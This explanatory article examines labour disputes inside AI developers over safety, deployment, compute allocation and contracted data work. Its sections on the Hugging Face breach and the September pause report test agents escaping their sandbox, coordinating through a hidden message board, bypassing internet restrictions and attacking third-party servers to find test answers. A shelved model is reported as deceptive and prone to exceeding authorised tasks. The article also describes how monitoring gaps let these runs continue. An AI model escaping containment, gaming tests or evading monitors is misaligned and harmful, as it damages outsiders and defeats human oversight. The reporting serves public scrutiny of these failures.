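# Labour conflicts inside AI companies over safety and deployment

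## Who is in conflict inside AI companies, and over what?

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a contract to put the company's Gemini models on the US military's classified networks, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed within days, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported a memo telling staff that the company "proudly" works with the armed forces.

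Labour conflicts over AI safety and deployment are between the people who build AI systems and those who run, fund or buy them. They arise at companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many concern deployment, which means releasing a model to the public, selling it to a customer or using it inside the company. Others concern safety measures, such as testing or monitoring, that reduce harm but take time, computing power or money, or hurt sales.

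### The parties and their powers

Researchers and engineers design and train the models. They want good pay and interesting work, and many also want a say in what the work is for. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the military contract had unsettled "a pride in doing AI for good." These employees have no formal authority over a release or a sale, but their skills are hard to replace and they learn early how a new model behaves. Much of their pay comes as equity (shares or rights to shares), so a researcher who objects to a profitable contract would also profit from it, in a small way, as a part-owner.

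Safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. They want time with a model before release and computing power to study it. They run the tests and draft the assessments that executives rely on, which gives them influence, though mostly as advisers. Some are as alarmed as outside critics. While employed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making models behave as intended, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

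Executives make most of the contested decisions. They want strong models, revenue and a lead over rivals, and those at Anthropic and OpenAI maintain that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. Boards of directors can replace a chief executive and overrule decisions, but they get much of their information from the executives they oversee. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have some powers over safety reporting. Investors supply the money for chips and data centres and want a return on it. They don't vote on individual releases, but an executive who needs more capital has reason to listen to them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported hoped-for valuations approaching $2 trillion for Anthropic and above $1 trillion for OpenAI.

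Deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model in their own work, want a reliable product with few restrictions on its use. Any of them can buy from another developer, and a government can also use its powers against the developer. Anthropic asked that the US military not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or automated warfare. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

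Data workers have the least power. They label, rate or filter the material that developers use to train and test models, and most of them work for contractors. In Nairobi, 51 annotators employed by the outsourcing firm Sama worked on material for OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2021 and 2022, including graphic and violent text and images. They said they earned less than two dollars an hour and did not know enough about the job beforehand. A developer can end a dispute with these workers by ending its contract with their employer.

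### Five decisions that people fight over

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed rules on who decides what. These rules show only who holds formal power, and OpenAI's may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company began rewriting its main safety document in August 2026.

The first conflict is over how long to test. In practice, testing ends when executives accept the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and can ask for further tests, but it only makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI has since tightened this process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.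 Staff below the leadership have also gained the power to interrupt work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

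Safety work also competes for computing power, since a chip checking a model cannot train one or serve a customer at the same time. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use in operation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, decides what resources the safety rules get. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee whether safety work has enough resources. Neither company's rules allow an ordinary safety researcher to veto a budget. OpenAI's board could order a change of course, but a researcher would first have to get its attention.

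The rules are clearest about release dates. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them. OpenAI wrote that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee, however, can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments. The full board can also reverse a decision.

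Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the trust when their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Safety findings sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That explanation does not show whether the advisory group, the executives or the board had the deciding say.

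Executives also choose customers and negotiate what they may do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with a policy on catastrophic risks, so a sale that many employees thought immoral could still pass. Once a contract is signed, control may shift to the buyer. The Pentagon has pressed developers for "any lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use a model for any purpose it considers legal. After Google signed, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that the company had accepted that it could not veto uses and had agreed to modify safety filters at the government's request.

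The remaining conflict is over what to tell outsiders. Executives and company lawyers decide most of this, subject to a legal minimum. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company publishes safety reports on its most advanced models to comply with a California statute and a European Union code of practice. Anthropic may redact its risk reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but it has promised to acknowledge each redaction and show the full text to at least 200 employees. Those employees can compare the two versions and complain if the public one is misleading. They cannot force publication, though the trust can demand an outside review.

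### Danger, use and pay

Some disputes concern what a model might do regardless of who uses it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter two months earlier calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Longer testing or a later release could in principle address such objections.

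Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October 2026. She resigned over the company's current military contracts, not speculation about an AI catastrophe, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori objected to technology that makes it easier "to escalate the brutality of war", and a more reliable model might make that easier still. Objections to how a customer uses a model call for the seller to refuse the sale or set contract limits it can enforce.

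Pay, workload, layoffs and dismissals are ordinary labour issues at AI developers, as elsewhere, and unions usually form over them. But the DeepMind staff who backed a union bid in spring 2026 wanted an end to military use of Google's AI, Fortune reported.

A single grievance can combine concerns about how customers use the models, how the models are tested, and jobs. The DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan about the Pentagon contract feared how the military might use Gemini, above all for mass surveillance. The researcher also complained that Google was supplying general-purpose models it had neither trained nor evaluated for such uses. As automation reduced headcounts across the industry, the researcher said, employees found it harder to mount the kind of resistance that had worked at Google in 2018. Stricter contract language would not have resolved the complaint about testing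 or the fear of job loss that kept employees quiet.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their usual names in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He asked what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no argument, but managers have to guess why people left. People who use voice tell managers what is wrong, but this takes effort and sometimes ends their careers.

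Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up first. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes that sequence. Before resigning, Turner spent about two months trying to stop the Pentagon contract, had lunch with the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and drafted a framework for government contracts that, by Turner's account, was never evaluated.

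Hirschman also gave a reason for staying that has little to do with affection. Unlike a customer who leaves a bad shop, an official who resigns over a disastrous policy still has to live under it, and may fear that it will get worse with one fewer critic inside. Coxon described much the same reasoning at Anthropic, writing that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to behave as responsibly.

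Hirschman argued that voice carries more weight when it is backed by a threat of exit that management believes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and 738 of the company's 770 employees said they would move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back. They had somewhere to go and would have taken most of the company's expertise with them. Altman returned within days. Google's staff were in a weaker position in 2026. A former employee who had resigned over an earlier military project told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had eroded workers' influence.

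Carrying out the threat to leave has a drawback. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so an organisation loses its best critics just when it needs them. He got the idea from Nigeria's state railway. As the service declined, the customers most likely to complain moved their freight to lorries, and its managers, who could count on public money, felt little pressure to improve.

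Something similar may be happening at DeepMind. Turner left in June 2026, and Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October, all three over military contracts, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Turner and Liguori had publicly criticised the company's handling of the Pentagon deal while they still worked there. Whether their former colleagues have since become quieter is unknown. Coxon's resignation seems to have had the opposite effect at Anthropic, where Hubinger and another senior researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly endorsed parts of the statement within two days.

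### Gaps in the evidence

Most accounts of these disputes come from people who left. They can speak more freely than colleagues who stayed, but they also gave up their jobs and have reason to present that choice as the right one. Companies seldom discuss personnel matters and often do not comment at all. Google, for example, did not respond in time for publication when AFP and Nolan asked about the Pentagon contract. Mint reported that after the October resignations, Google pointed to its channels for ethical concerns and its ban on retaliation, but outsiders cannot tell from that how the company handled any particular objection.

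Accounts from both sides do not always settle what happened. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company alleged sexual discrimination by Beiermeister, who denies it, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The timing could reflect retaliation or coincidence. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and named the research areas whose leaders now report to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Both accounts may well describe the same reorganisation.

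The biggest gap in the public record is probably the arguments that safety staff win early. A manager who agrees to two more weeks of testing has no reason to announce it, and neither does an executive who drops a customer after a private objection. Anthropic investigates staff reports of possible breaches of its safety policy and updates its board on them every quarter, but it doesn't have to tell the public, even when it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk. Some defeats also stay hidden, because non-disparagement clauses can forbid people from criticising the company after they leave. A tally of resignations and open letters therefore misses an unknown number of both wins and defeats.

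## Who pays for safety measures?

A developer that adopts a safety measure gives up some mix of time, computing power, staff hours, sales and users. Different people bear these losses, and the safety staff who ask for a measure usually bear only a small share.

A delay affects the product team first, because its members have promised executives and business customers a launch date and are held responsible for missing it. Shareholders receive revenue later and lose some of it permanently, because a model that launches a month late has a month less before a better one replaces it. Customers wait longer for the improvement. Safety staff lose nothing from the delay itself, but everyone else presses them to finish.

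Safety measures use computing power that research and product teams share. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required automated monitors whenever its stronger models use software tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitors add roughly 20% overhead, so a team with chips for six such tests can now run five. Shareholders pay for any extra chips unless the company passes the cost on to customers through higher prices or tighter usage limits.

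Safety measures also take staff time, which is harder to buy. After a security failure in July, OpenAI moved employees onto security, safety and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), which presumably delayed their other projects. Some measures would change where people work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Adler also doubted the safety gain would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

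Shareholders, including most staff, who hold equity, bear the loss of sales and users. Customers can usually buy from someone else. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later releases, so much of what it had spent on the model was not wasted.

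### The cost of leaving a measure out

A developer that skips a safety measure keeps the savings if nothing goes wrong, but other people may pay for much of the damage if something does. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

In the best-documented failure, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI, the congressman Casar (2026)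 wrote that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another and that some 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI says its customers lost nothing. Its agents harmed Hugging Face and a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used that customer's application as a base for further attacks. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations that its agents got around their security controls or otherwise affected their systems. One agent got into an Australian health-services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Data workers can also suffer from missing safeguards when they label disturbing material without adequate support.

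OpenAI bore some of the consequences itself. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. But legal bills and bad publicity may not match what outsiders lost, and they come long after the decision to skip the safety measure.

### Two rivals and one month

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready and must choose whether to test it for another month. All numbers in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars.

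If developers A and B launch at the same time, each earns 100. If one launches a month before the other, the early one earns 140 and the late one 60. The extra month of testing costs 10. A model launched without that testing has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, which would cost its developer 200, the rival 100 (because customers lose trust in the whole industry) and outsiders 600. On average, a launch without the extra testing costs its developer 20, the rival 10 and outsiders 60.

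| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A earns 90, B earns 90; outsiders lose 0 | A earns 40, B earns 120; outsiders lose 60 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 120, B earns 40; outsiders lose 60 | A earns 70, B earns 70; outsiders lose 120 |

For example, if A delays while B releases, A earns 60, minus 10 for testing and 10 for the expected damage from an accident by B, which leaves 40.

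If B delays, A earns 120 by releasing and 90 by delaying. If B releases, A earns 70 by releasing and 40 by delaying. A earns 30 more by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn 70, although each would have earned 90 if both had delayed. Outsiders do worst of all, and they have no say in either decision. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

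A shared rule can change the result. If the law requires the extra month and fines a developer more than 30 for skipping it, both companies delay. If inspectors catch only half the violators, the fine has to exceed 60. The rule must cover both companies, because a court order that binds only A leaves A with 40 while B earns 120. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for roughly this kind of order, which would stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If a third developer outside the rule could take more than 20 from each company during the month, A and B would both prefer no rule. American developers and officials make this argument about China.

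Liability for harm can deter early release without an inspector. Suppose that a developer must compensate outsiders in full, which adds 60 to the average cost of releasing early. If B delays, A now earns 60 by releasing early and 90 by delaying. If B releases early, A earns 10 by doing the same and 40 by delaying. A therefore earns more by delaying in both cases. However, victims have to trace the harm to the right company, and the company has to be able to pay. In this example, A still releases early if it expects to pay less than half of what outsiders lose.

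Two rivals might also both delay without the law, since they launch models repeatedly. Suppose each delays its releases until the other cheats, then releases early from then on. A company that cheats gains 30 in that round and loses 20 in every later one. Delaying is the better choice if the companies value each round at 60% or more of the one before it. But this only works if each can see whether the other did the testing.

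A could also have reason to delay without any action by a rival or a court. If A's own average loss from an accident rises above 50, A does better to delay whatever B does. With these numbers, that happens once A puts the chance of an accident above 25% instead of 10%. Executives who have never seen a serious accident may well release, but may stop after their first one.

### The promise of 20%

The best-known early dispute was over computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

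Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that executives had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to its 20% of compute. Outsiders cannot check this without usage figures from OpenAI.

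The promise was easy to erode because it covered a share of what OpenAI owned on one date, and that share became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. The team also had to ask for its allocation, and each request competed with the needs of fast-growing products. Keeping the promise would have immediately disadvantaged product teams, other researchers and shareholders. When OpenAI broke it, the safety staff lost their experiments, and anyone who would later have relied on the results lost out too. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

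The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to the cost of each monitored task. The total therefore grows as the company runs more of these tasks, and safety staff do not have to ask for it each time.

### The warnings before the breach

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new security measures followed. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported this in The New York Times on 29 September 2026, in an article also available from DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

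The reporters saw messages containing the warning, but the claim that nothing changed comes only from the employees, whom they did not name. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said OpenAI takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognises "a need to move faster". The article reports no denial of the exchange.

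OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the warning. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It used this software on many of its training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff worked with, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI wrote that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face if it had been running. People familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default, and that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

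OpenAI had later chances to stop. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and over the following weeks agents turned the store into a message board. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. But the people in charge did not know the board existed or what it meant, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. They got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. Casar added that security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that OpenAI let the evaluations continue both times. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

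The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI built its tests for speed and left a known safeguard off them, and that at least two employees had objected. It does not quite show that a rush to release caused the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on that model.

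On 10 August, members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter asking whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The lawmakers later complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the pauses stopped

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August, but it had begun earlier. Altman had said on 28 July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also stopped research tasks in which its strongest models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked these tasks one by one and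 let some resume.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its rules require the strictest safeguards. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The main measure in OpenAI's August announcement was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI described the halt in the past tense, so it had probably ended by then. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, with no restart date, and many Astra tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first, a rare case of safety staff getting priority for computing power.

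The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when OpenAI was training an agent to search an offline copy of the web. When the search went badly, the agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. A monitor caught this within about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer took it up three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half more hours, because it did not stop automatically as expected and, despite OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, there was confusion over whether anyone should stop it.

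OpenAI abandoned the model that had bypassed its internet restrictions. It then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its defences, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Public statements conflict about when this pause ended. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until there was independent oversight, in a letter prompted by the company's dismissal of three safety researchers. But OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* likewise counted 11 days. The company had also said publicly, six days before the letter, that training was running again, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access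 over security risks* shows. The lawmakers were probably relying on OpenAI's September announcement.

OpenAI has resumed training, but its most capable models now train on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. Agents that OpenAI had assigned to attack its own systems had found a route to the internet through almost every service it had left connected. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

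OpenAI's shareholders and research staff bore most of the burden. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Shareholders paid for whatever computing power had gone into the abandoned model. Researchers lost weeks on their own projects, and engineers rebuilt systems that had been good enough in June. Customers seem to have lost little beyond having to wait longer for the next model. Outsiders gained most from the new safeguards and paid nothing for them, though some had already been harmed in July because the safeguards were not in place.

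### A letter asking for a shared rule

Each pause was one company's decision, whereas the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, sought joint action. It called for tools to slow AI development. Its signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they wanted the US government's help in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, which is A's problem in the table.

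The letter had support from company leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both companies endorsed the text, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* the day after the letter came out. Signing therefore carried little of the risk of opposing an employer, and it committed nobody to anything. The letter called for a way to slow AI development, but no company stopped a training run because of it.

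On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers having to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI complained that it makes decisions like the pause without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

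That complaint is fair, but the proposal does not yet answer it. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the limits, so A may still have to guess whether B has complied.

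Developers did slow down on their own, despite what the letter implied. OpenAI did so twice. Anthropic said in August that its most capable models needed no pause with its safeguards in place, but later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. These stops were short, and a company that can afford an 11-day pause may not be able to afford one of six months.

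### Does safety pay for itself?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic often argue that safety and commercial success support each other, because customers want products they can trust and accidents are expensive. This amounts to claiming that a developer's own losses from an accident are large enough to make it delay deployment without any rule requiring it to.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument well. OpenAI stopped its release because of deception and overreach, which were safety problems, but which a business that lets software act on its behalf would also call defects. By giving up the launch, OpenAI avoided selling a product that might have embarrassed it in front of the customers it most wants.

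The Hugging Face case doesn't fit this pattern well. OpenAI had strong controls on the products it sold. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. It had left those controls off partly for a sound reason, since testing the worst a model can do requires looser limits. But it had also left off monitoring, which would have limited the models only if someone acted on an alert. OpenAI's controls were weaker in internal tests, where a failure hurt third parties, than in its products, where paying customers would have noticed one.

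The executives' reported reply to the two employees supports the same conclusion. If they had believed that monitoring would pay for itself, the launch date would have been a poor reason to refuse it. In hindsight it might well have paid for itself, since the extra computing power for those tests probably cost much less than weeks of frozen research. OpenAI has since changed its mind about the odds. But its November appeal for common standards is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the argument, because a company whose caution always paid off commercially would not need to bind its rivals.

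Staff may influence whether a company adopts safety measures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, though the article does not give their reasons. If Freedman is right, researchers who are hard to replace have leverage over their employer, which risks losing them if it omits a safeguard. Hugging Face had no such leverage before the attack.

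## What costs fall on contracted data workers?

Some safety measures depend on data workers, whose health may suffer if they handle violent or sexual content. These workers have no say in which measures a developer adopts, and unlike OpenAI's researchers, they can seldom win anything by threatening to leave.

### How models learn from people's judgements

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, that OpenAI built a detector for harmful text because no team could have cleaned that much material by hand. To build such a detector, the developer first defines categories, such as hate speech or sexual abuse, and collects passages that may belong in them. Workers read and label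 each passage. The detector trains on these examples until it can sort unlabelled passages. Engineers then use it to filter out harmful answers before they reach the chatbot's users. They can also use it to remove similar text from the training data of later models.

People have to judge the hard cases. In March 2022, a worker in Nairobi asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story still counted as sexual violence if the rape victim later seemed to consent. The document TIME saw contains no reply.

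Rating-based training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches a chatbot how to answer. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a worker picks the better one. A separate "reward model" trains on thousands of these choices to score any answer. In the standard formula, the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The chatbot then trains to write answers that score highly. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read, but it also reproduces the workers' mistakes. If workers have no time to check medical answers, the reward model will tend to favour ones that merely sound right.

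### What each link in the chain decides

In the Kenyan case, OpenAI chose the material and the categories and agreed to pay the contractor, Sama, $12.50 per hour of labelling. Sama hired the workers, set their wages and targets, and arranged counselling. The workers decided which label to give each piece of material.

This division let each company deny some responsibility for workers' pay and conditions. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Both companies may be right, but a client that negotiates the price also limits what the contractor can spend on wages and care. Outsiders also struggle to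 establish who the client is, since OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama is based in San Francisco, employs labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India, and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. In late 2021 it signed three contracts with OpenAI, worth about $200,000 in total. Perrigo counted around three dozen workers in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Other accounts give a figure of 51 annotators, which may include people on other tasks. The passages they labelled ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, bestiality, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

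Accounts of the pace differ widely. Three employees told TIME that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the project, recalled reading up to 700 a day, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. Over a nine-hour shift, a worker would have nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 passages, about two minutes at 250, and 46 seconds at 700.

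The evidence on pay is better because TIME saw payslips. Most workers earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit material. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Sama gave an hourly range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax but would not say which jobs paid the most. By TIME's figures, workers took home 11 to 16 cents of each dollar that OpenAI agreed to pay.

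All four employees whom TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a passage about bestiality in front of a child. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, because pressure to produce left little time for it. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a right to counselling helps little if using it makes a worker fall behind on targets. Okinyi said he began avoiding people after reading about rapists. His pregnant wife said he had changed and left him.

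Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. Sama ended the pilot when its East African staff objected, cancelled all its other work for OpenAI and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting.

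Four employees said managers gave them a different reason, which was bad publicity. TIME published an investigation of Sama's work moderating content for Facebook on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. The timing fits either explanation, and both may have contributed.

The cancellation spared workers the material but cut their income. Most moved to other projects that didn't pay the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the workers answered that the work was how they fed their families.

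### The union and the petition

On 1 May 2023, about 200 people who moderated content for Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a union, according to Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*. They worked for the contractors Sama and Majorel. Hundreds had joined the African Content Moderators Union by October, but organisers told BusinessLIVE (2023) that some members feared losing their jobs if their employers found out. Sama said it supported its employees' right to unionise, according to Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023).

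In July 2023 Okinyi and three colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They wanted a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. They wrote that their temporary contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". Sama answered that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and no longer worked with OpenAI (The Standard, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). Parliament does not appear to have published any findings.

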